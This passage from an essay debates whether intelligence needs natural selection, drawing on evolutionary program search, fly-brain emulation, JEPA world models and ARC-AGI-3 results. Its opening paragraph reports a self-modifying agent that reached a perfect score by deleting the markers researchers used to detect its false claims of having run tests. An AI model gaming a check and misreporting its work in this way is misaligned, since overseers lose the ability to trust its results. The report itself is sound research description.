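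The researchers also tried to select for versions that made fewer false reports of having run tests. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. The researchers had set the goal, but selection favoured whatever raised the score, which wasn't what they had meant.

In the original system, people wrote the procedure for producing new versions. In a 2026 successor, which Zhang, Clune and others call hyperagents, the program can also rewrite that procedure. They reported gains in programming, reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. People still chose the tasks and how to score them.

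### Random changes to a language model's weights

Other researchers have applied an evolutionary method to the language model itself. In September 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues at Cognizant used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in models with up to eight billion of them. The computer makes a number of copies, adds small random changes to the weights of each, scores them on a task and combines the changes:

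new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

Each copy's score counts relative to the average. Suppose a weight is 2. One copy changes it by +0.1 and scores 1 above the average, while another changes it by −0.1 and scores 1 below. Multiplying each change by its relative score gives +0.1 in both cases, so the weight goes up.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to make a target number. For instance, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. The smallest model got almost no answers right at first. Reinforcement learning left its accuracy below 1%, while evolution strategies raised it to about 14%.

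They needed only 30 copies at a time, which is surprising because a random change to so many weights usually achieves little. Pretraining had probably already brought the network to a point where many different changes would improve its score. But in January 2026, Immanuel Abdi and colleagues reported that models adjusted by this method lost more of their earlier abilities than models trained by reinforcement learning.

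Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues went further in November 2025 and trained a small language model from scratch using evolution strategies with very large populations. These methods are practical for their model because it used only whole numbers, for which the usual calculation of slopes doesn't work. But they are still the same kind of process as ordinary training. The computer averages all the copies instead of keeping some and discarding others, and the average estimates the slope that ordinary training calculates directly.

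### Goals, worlds and stakes

Defenders of the strict selection view reply that people wrote the goals and the worlds in all these experiments, and that the programs had nothing at stake. Each of these three claims is true of only some of the experiments.

The part about worlds is the hardest to escape, but Clune and three colleagues at Uber tried in 2019. Their system, POET, trained simulated two-legged walkers while also generating the landscapes they walked on. It periodically added gaps, stumps or rough ground to a landscape, and kept the new versions that were neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. It also tested walkers from one landscape on others. Some of the resulting landscapes were so difficult that walkers trained directly on them got stuck, but POET had solved them with walkers that trained on other landscapes first. Avida's programs likewise had to evolve simpler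 functions before they could evolve EQU.

| Experiment | Who set the goal | Who made the world | What happens to a program that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida | Researchers rewarded logic functions | Researchers | Offspring of other programs replace it |
| *Computational Life* | Nobody | Researchers | Other programs overwrite it |
| *AutoML-Zero* | Researchers | Researchers | The search makes no copies of it and later removes it |
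| The discovered learning rule | Researchers and game designers | Game designers | Training adjusts the rule |
| AlphaEvolve | Whoever supplies the scoring program | Often mathematics itself | The search stops building on it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | Programmers whose software had faults | It usually stays in the archive |
| POET | Researchers rewarded walking | The search, within limits that researchers set | A better walker replaces it |

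Nobody set goals for the soup, so the complaint about goals doesn't apply to it, but it produced nothing that anyone would call intelligent. The complaint about invented worlds applies only partly to AlphaEvolve, because nobody made up the facts about matrix multiplication for the experiment. But people chose all of its goals. No experiment here avoids both complaints and also produces something clever.

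Whether programs in Avida and the soup have anything at stake depends on the definition. They can disappear and leave no descendants, which is all that natural selection requires. But they have no stake if having one means registering danger and acting to avoid it, as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. The first replicating molecules on Earth presumably registered nothing either, so a defender who dismisses the soup on these grounds has to explain how selection among such molecules could have led to creatures with something to lose.

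It also isn't obvious why it should matter that people wrote the world, since animals didn't choose the laws of physics either. The objection holds only if a world that people write is too limited to keep selection going. Researchers can test that by running such worlds for a long time and seeing whether they stop producing anything new.

### Whether novelty runs out

Life has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing novelty with no limit in sight, and so far no program has clearly done this.

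One of the first attempts was Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He released a hand-written program that copied itself, and parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions. Other programs evolved resistance, and some exploited the parasites. But these developments came early, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's results as limited. In 1998, Mark Bedau and colleagues measured how many new adaptations persisted and spread, and found that the total kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined.

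The newer soups gave mixed results. On a two-dimensional grid, programs in a variant of the language Forth were still competing after 20,000 steps, with several slightly different replicators and no overall winner. In another soup that used one long string instead of many short ones, replicators changed over time but stayed broadly similar, and the shortest hardly changed at all. Once a program copies itself reliably, more complicated programs seem to gain no advantage from their surroundings.

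POET offers the clearest test of why novelty stops. In 2020 its designers counted the new landscapes that a walker eventually crossed. The original system described each landscape with a handful of numbers, such as the width of the gaps, and its count gradually levelled off. An improved version used small networks to draw landscapes of almost any shape, and its count was still rising steadily when the experiment ended. The original stalled because it could describe only a limited range of landscapes, and a richer description delayed the stall. Even in the improved version, though, every landscape was ground for a two-legged walker to cross, so the new challenges didn't require a change in ability as large as the step from crawling to talking.

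People have had to enlarge each world by hand once the search had exhausted it, which gives some support to the selection view in practice. This doesn't show that search must exhaust every written world.

A long experiment with bacteria suggests that a rich environment may matter less than it seems. Since 1988, Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks of the same dilute sugar solution, a much simpler environment than a forest or a sea. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria were still getting better at growing in it, though ever more slowly. One population had also evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the species normally can't do, although citrate had been in every flask from the beginning. Novelty may run out in software partly because the organisms start out so simple. The first program in Avida had 50 instructions, while *E.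 coli* has a genome of 4.6 million base pairs and a working chemistry that can take on new uses.

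## Copying an evolved brain without repeating its evolution

Even if search programs never produce a mind, people could try to copy one that evolution has already produced. The copy would have an evolved design without an evolutionary history of its own. Nobody has yet made a complete working copy of any brain. The most advanced attempts involve the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a good test case because defenders of the strict selection view rank a fly above every possible machine.

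### Mapping a fly's brain

Copying a brain starts with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain. Other researchers had already cut the brain of one female fly into thousands of thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice. It made mistakes, so fly laboratories, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers corrected the tracings by hand, which took about 33 person-years. Other programs located the synapses and estimated which chemical each neuron releases, since some chemicals excite the next neuron and others inhibit it.

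The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The software had detected about 130 million synapses, but the team could match fewer than half of their receiving ends to a known neuron. The strong connections mostly agree with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. One exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells. Its main neurons vary a lot from fly to fly, so a map of one fly is least reliable there as a guide to others.

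### A running model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a program. Each model neuron has a voltage v that rests at −52 millivolts (mV). When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and v drops back to its resting level. In between, v follows a simple rule:

change in v per millisecond = (input − (v + 52)) ÷ 20

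Each time a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 mV per synapse to the input of the neurons it connects to, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. The input then fades within a few milliseconds. With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only through a connection of at least about 160 synapses. Most connections have fewer than ten, so a neuron usually fires because many spikes arrive close together. The researchers could adjust only the 0.275 mV value. They took the rest from earlier work on flies and from the connectome, and did not train the model.

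When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled them.

They then compared the model with living flies. Using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time, they watched whether the proboscis moved:

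| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding this screen.

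Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. The model also identified the neurons already known to make a fly groom its antennae when they are touched. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron in that circuit, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it.

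Feeding and grooming are simple responses, and a fly can do much more. Still, Hiesinger thinks a copy of human intelligence would need every molecule of the original, and this model simulates none. It treats all neurons as identical except for their connections and the neurotransmitter each one releases. The researchers also didn't have to grow a brain from a genome, because they started from a fully grown one.

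### Training the missing values

Modelling the fly's visual system took training as well as a wiring map. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the brain that detects motion, using earlier maps instead of FlyWire. Their network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The maps supplied the wiring but not how quickly each cell type responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse, which left 734 unknown values. The researchers found these by gradient descent, training the network to estimate motion in film clips without using any recordings of brain activity.

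The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the predictions of the ten that did best on the film clips with findings from 26 earlier studies of real flies. For all 32 cell types where experiments had settled the question, the typical prediction was right about whether the cell responds more to light or to dark. The models also correctly identified two families of cells that respond to movement in particular directions. With random values in place of trained ones, the network still got light and dark right but did poorly on direction. Training with only a rough map of which cell types connect also gave poor predictions.

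This combines the rival methods of the selection and engineering views. Evolution provided the wiring, and training filled in what the map didn't show. But the trained versions did not always work the same way. In real flies, a cell called T4c responds to upward movement. In some trained versions it preferred upward movement, in some downward, and in some neither. Their average errors on the film clips were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The versions that matched real flies did only slightly better than the others, so a network can do its task almost as well while working differently inside.

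### Connecting the brain to a body

A fly's brain normally controls a body, and researchers had already built simulated fly bodies. NeuroMechFly, a published model based on X-ray scans of a real fly, has 87 joints, and a second team has published a simulated fly that walks and flies. Both use trained controllers rather than a copied brain. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) goes further by building the connectome into the controller.

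In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes a combination of Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and the NeuroMechFly body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the program reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's team picked by hand. One sets the speed, two steer, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon also concedes that the visual model's activity is "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

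Critics objected that most of the fly-like behaviour came from the body rather than the brain model. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into coordinated steps. Eon's model has none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body like this can make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The foundation promotes research on brain emulation, so it isn't hostile to the goal. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon, isn't hostile to it either. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good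 evidence.

Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. But Preserving Hope points out that by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Eon's announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, also gives that model's accuracy as 95%. That figure matches the proboscis screen but not the full set of predictions.

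The critics are right about the video, but their objection doesn't affect the earlier results, because Shiu and Lappalainen compared their models with living flies. Eon could test the embodied version by shuffling the connection strengths again. If the simulated fly behaved just as well afterward, the copied wiring would be contributing nothing.

Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, so researchers can start to replace the ready-made controllers. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes keep working in a body with engineered actuators, but coordination still needs stand-ins.

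### What a connectome leaves out

A wiring diagram is a record of structure at one moment. FlyWire and the models built from it leave out several things that affect behaviour:

- Electrical synapses pass current directly from one neuron to another. The FlyWire images aren't sharp enough to identify them.
- Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, often at a distance. A hungry fly and a full one can have the same wiring but react differently to sugar.
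- Neurons differ in their shape, their ion channels and the receptors at their synapses. Some are active without any input, whereas every neuron in Shiu's model is silent until something excites it.
- Synapses change with experience. The models' connections stay fixed while they run, so they can't learn.

These gaps explain some of the wrong predictions. The model did not predict that a cell type called Usnea is important for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, a kind of signalling molecule, so they interfered with a gene it needs to process them. This had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea itself. The model also failed for some inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent does nothing.

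The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. But recent recordings show that the wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads through the worm, partly because many signals travel outside the synapses. This doesn't make copying impossible in principle, since biologists can measure chemicals and ion channels, but a faithful copy needs far more data than a wiring map.

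### From flies to people

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Max Schons and colleagues, identifies this lack of data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. The report describes it as increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars. This assessment of the field's prospects isn't entirely independent, because co-author Philip Shiu now works at Eon.

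A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has roughly 600,000 times as many. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for mapping the mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the tracings by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, so most of the savings would have to come from better software or from labels that make neurons easier to tell apart. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, a timeline that The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls ambitious.

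The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,000 in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030, according to MxSchons GmbH's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. Even at $1 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion, and the map would still lack the cell properties and chemistry that the fly models lack. Computing power may be a smaller problem. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* notes that large computer clusters have already run simulations of highly simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain. Without the right data, though, such a simulation doesn't copy any actual brain.

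### Living neurons in a game

Another line of research uses evolved neurons without the brain's evolved arrangement of them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the cells, and activity in certain regions of the culture moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular signal. When it missed, they received four seconds of irregular stimulation. The researchers predicted that the cells would change their activity to avoid the unpredictable signal.

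The cultures' rallies were longer on average in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. Cultures that received no feedback didn't improve in this way. But the improvement was modest, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session instead of building on the last one.

The paper's title said that the neurons "learn and exhibit sentience". About 30 researchers objected in the same journal in 2023 that the evidence supported neither sentience nor intelligence. Kagan's group replied that by "sentience" it meant only responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. The word is unhelpful, since most people take sentience to mean feeling something. "Learning" is easier to defend, because the change depended on feedback. Still, the stimulation may merely have altered the cells' firing for a while in a way that happened to improve control of the paddle. The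 cultures without feedback don't entirely rule this out, because they also received less stimulation. Lasting improvement from one day to the next would be better evidence of learning.

Later work has made learning more plausible but hasn't settled the question. Researchers connected with the Pong project reported that the cultures did better than three standard reinforcement learning programs when each program had only as much practice as the cells. The programs do far better with more practice, so the result is about how quickly the cultures improve. Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected small clumps of mouse brain tissue to a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. Most of the clumps did better when a program used earlier results to choose which neurons to stimulate than when it chose at random, so part of the improvement is due to the program.

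Selection never favoured these cultures for playing Pong or for their arrangement on a chip. It did produce the cells and their ability to adjust their connections, so a defender of the strict view can still credit evolution with whatever the cultures learn. The experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim that a learner must have something at stake, because although the cells were alive, the researchers fed them whether they won or lost.

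### What a faithful copy would show

Suppose researchers eventually copy a fly so well that the copy navigates, learns and copes with new situations as the original would have. Its intelligence would still owe a great deal to selection, which produced the design. But the researchers would not have repeated that selection to make the copy, and they would not need to repeat it to make a thousand more.

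"Intelligence arises only through selection" can mean that every intelligent design must originate in selection, or that every intelligent thing must itself be a product of selection among living things. A faithful copy of an evolved brain would refute the second claim but not the first, because the copied design would still have come from selection. An engineer who wants a working machine may not care about this distinction, but a copy would be a poor answer to someone who doubts that people could design a mind themselves.

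A defender of the selection view can answer that the copy only borrows its intelligence. In one sense it does, but so does a living fly, which inherited its brain's design and did none of the evolving. The copy gets its design through a microscope and a computer instead of an egg, and it isn't obvious why that should matter. Even the theory that ties a part's function to its history might favour the copy. Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, whereas a copied fly would resemble real flies because someone had reproduced parts that selection had kept. Whether this is the right kind of reproduction is open to dispute, but the copy would have a much better claim than Swampman to having parts with functions.

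The other answer is that a simulated fly has nothing at stake. Virtual sugar doesn't feed it, and if it "dies", someone can restart the program. This is a fair description of Eon's fly, and copying more of the brain wouldn't change it. But the objection is to how the fly lives, not how it came about. Engineers could put the copied brain in a small robot that had to find its own power and would be lost for good if it failed. If the copied fly then avoided danger as well as a living one does, a defender who still denied it was intelligent would have to argue that intelligence requires a living body.

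## What engineered systems have achieved and what it shows

LeCun's plan is for people to design an intelligent system themselves rather than copy the design that evolution produced in the brain. Since he published the plan in 2022, he and his former colleagues at Meta have built several versions of its central part, a world model that learns from video.

### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

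They call this kind of model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a network describes its input, such as a small patch of a video. During training, a program hides some patches of a clip. One network, the encoder, computes embeddings for the patches that are still visible, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches. A copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and supplies the right answers:

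loss = size of the difference between the predictor's embeddings and the copy's embeddings

The system predicts an embedding of the missing patches instead of drawing them. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one for the position of a rolling ball and one for the angle of a fluttering leaf. If the predictor is off by 0.1 on the ball and 0.8 on the leaf, the loss is 0.9. If the encoder then changes so that the second number is always 0, the predictor learns to get it right, and the loss falls to 0.1. So training favours embeddings that leave out unpredictable details.

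It also favours a useless solution, which researchers call collapse. If the first number is always 0 as well, the loss falls to zero and the embeddings describe nothing. V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 model, avoids collapse by making the copy's weights a running average of the encoder's past weights and never adjusting the copy directly to reduce the loss. Some newer models drop the copy and add a penalty that keeps the embeddings from all becoming the same, as *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) does for a robot planner.

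### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder took no actions during this training, so it could not learn what effects its actions would have. The researchers therefore froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm moved. This training data did not include labels for the arm's task or whether it succeeded.

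To use the model, a person gives it a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for movements that minimise an energy:

energy of a plan = size of the difference between the embedding predicted after the plan and the embedding of the goal picture

The system starts with hundreds of random movements, keeps those with the lowest energy, tries new ones close to them and repeats this several times. The arm makes the first movement of the best plan, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again. In one test, the movement with the lowest energy went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Replanning after every movement can correct this error.

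The researchers tried the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations, and ran 20 trials of each task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
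| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else than at grasping alone, which is odd because the longer task includes grasping. There were so few trials that this may be chance, but V-JEPA 2's advantage over Octo on most tasks is too large to explain that way.

Predicting embeddings also saved time. The researchers gave the same tasks to a planner that used Cosmos, a video-generation model. It took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates. Picking up an object and putting it down takes up to 18 movements, so each attempt with Cosmos took over an hour, and none succeeded. Assran and colleagues say that V-JEPA 2 did better at every skill, but the two tied at grasping a box, each with a 20% success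 rate.

The percentages don't reflect how much people helped the robot. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. For the pick-up tasks, they also supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and set how many movements the planner would make toward each. The robot therefore did not have to work out that it must grasp a cup before moving it.

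### Which of LeCun's modules exist

Measured against LeCun's list of six modules, the robot system is about half finished:

| Module | What the V-JEPA 2 robot system has |
|---|---|
| Perception | The trained encoder |
| World model | The predictor, which is reliable for a few steps and gives one future, not several |
| Cost | The distance from a picture that people supply, with no equivalent of pain or hunger and no critic |
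| Short-term memory | Recent frames, but no store of past states and their costs |
| Actor | The search through candidate movements |
| Configurator | Nothing; people choose the subgoals |

Other laboratories built critics for game-playing programs long ago, so some of the missing parts are better understood than others. The difficulty is making all the parts work together, which is Clune's objection to building intelligence by hand.

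Research in 2026 has mostly improved existing parts. *GURU* (2026) describes a study by Terver and colleagues that varied the encoder, the predictor, the training objective and the planner in turn. A model combining the best choices beat two strong earlier models on simulated and real robot data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder and trains the predictor on far more robot data from several types of robot. Its results don't directly show how much better it is than V-JEPA 2, because the training data are so different.

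Researchers have done some work on the gaps too. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points to planners that work at more than one level, which might eventually find their own subgoals. A probabilistic version of JEPA can represent several possible futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), its designers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

Mathematicians have also found conditions under which the method is sure to work. Suppose a few hidden quantities, such as the positions and speeds of some objects, determine what a camera records. *GURU* reports recent proofs that a model of this type, with a penalty that pushes its embeddings towards a bell curve, will recover those quantities if the rules by which they change stay the same and chance only adds noise. That is encouraging for a robot in a kitchen, where gravity doesn't change. But the guarantee doesn't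 cover a world whose rules change, which is the case Lehman and colleagues worry about.

Engineers can assemble some of LeCun's parts into a machine that handles unfamiliar cups in an unfamiliar room. This is evidence against the view that the parts could never work together. We can conclude little from it about human-level intelligence, since no JEPA model is close to learning to drive in 20 hours. Meanwhile, the language models that LeCun considers a dead end have improved much faster, at least on tests.

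### Adding up ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the clearest attempt to measure how far machines have come by scoring abilities separately. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades from the results of human intelligence tests. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points:

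| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points in two years, and newer models would presumably score higher, but how close this puts them to 100% depends on how we combine the scores for each ability. Adding them assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, so a machine with full marks in everything except storing long-term memories, where it got zero, would score 90%. A person with the same abilities could pass any exam today but would not remember taking it tomorrow, and nobody could train them for a new job.

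If we combine the ten scores with a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, a single zero makes the result zero, and GPT-5 gets 0% instead of 57%. This is too harsh, since GPT-5 is plainly useful for some tasks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes a middle course and uses a range of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. Which average is right depends on what we want the machine to do. It needs a lot of long-term memory to run a school, for example, but hardly any to translate a letter.

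A deeper problem is that psychologists found the ten abilities on the list by studying how people differ. If people who are good at one vocabulary test tend to be good at another, the tests probably measure a common ability. This method can't detect anything that all healthy people have to much the same extent. Everyone who takes an intelligence test wants things, notices when a plan has stopped making sense and knows roughly what a test is, so none of these appears on the list. A machine could therefore score 100% and still lack something that all healthy people have.

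*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition leaves out autonomous action and, although it covers many subjects, does not require a system to cope with conditions unlike those it trained on. Both omissions matter to defenders of the selection view, who care more about acting for oneself in an unfamiliar world than about knowledge or arithmetic.

GPT-5's abilities developed together, largely through training a single network. No team at OpenAI built a reading module and then attached a mathematics module to it. The ten scores in the table measure the result of that joint development, so they also aren't evidence that anyone can build a mind by adding parts.

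### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests some of what the ten abilities leave out. It consists of simple turn-based games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them private so that companies can't train on them.

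Finishing a game isn't enough for a high score, because the score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. At launch ARC Prize squared this ratio, so a program that took ten times as many actions as a person got 1% for the level. The best scores on the private games have risen very quickly:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
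| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The first figure comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the others come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. *Results* also lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, both in November. These scores are probably comparable to Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%, since *Results* lists the higher score for GPT-6.

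Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the program that passes each picture of the game to the model and sends the model's chosen action back. ARC Prize uses the same simple harness for every company's models. In July, OpenAI criticised this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 could see its recent moves and some brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, and it lost the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

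According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that only a standard setup without special settings for each company allows fair comparisons. ARC Prize was also cautious because a harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games. The Decoder also reported that in ARC Prize's test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that its builder says scored 63.1% on the public games in May, when the best models without a harness still scored below 1% on the private games.

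By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score. The harness can't be the whole explanation for Astra's score, contrary to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's memory settings are general features that it also uses in its ordinary products, not strategies for these games. With them, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3%. Astra scored at least 96.7% with similar features, even without extended reasoning, so most of the difference must come from the model.

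A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also play badly. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and it can reasonably want a model that does. But engineers made both the network and the software around it, so which of the two an ability belongs to hardly matters to the dispute about whether people can build intelligence.

With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize found that it wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In effect, it built a small world model of each game out of text. This shows that a system of the general type LeCun dismisses can work out how a small, unfamiliar world behaves. It doesn't refute him, because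 his doubts about language models concern video and the physical world, where a few lines of shorthand can't describe everything that matters.

Chollet's definition of intelligence gives a system less credit for skills acquired with a lot of prior knowledge, and Astra had seen far more text than any person could read. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules, a clear end and no element of chance, unlike most situations in life.

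Success on one test of novelty can also be a poor guide to success on the next. According to ARC Prize, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small each scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of static puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, though differences in harness may explain some of that gap.

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that early successes lie on a continuous path to human intelligence, so that every improvement counts as progress towards it. He credited the idea to the linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

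The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she identifies is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards thinking machines, but she expected that such steps would not overcome the obstacle of common sense.

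Steady progress doesn't by itself show that a method can lead to general intelligence. For example, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess mainly through fast search, and it couldn't have played draughts. Many people, including Douglas Hofstadter, had thought that a program would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level.

However, an invalid inference can still have a true conclusion, so Dreyfus and Mitchell need a reason to think that the progress machines have made can't lead to intelligence. Critics have often said where that progress would stop, and checking those claims is one way to look for such a reason. In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later one beat him. The Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense seems to show whom "they" refers to, were meant to defeat statistical language models, but models now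 do well on an enlarged version. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

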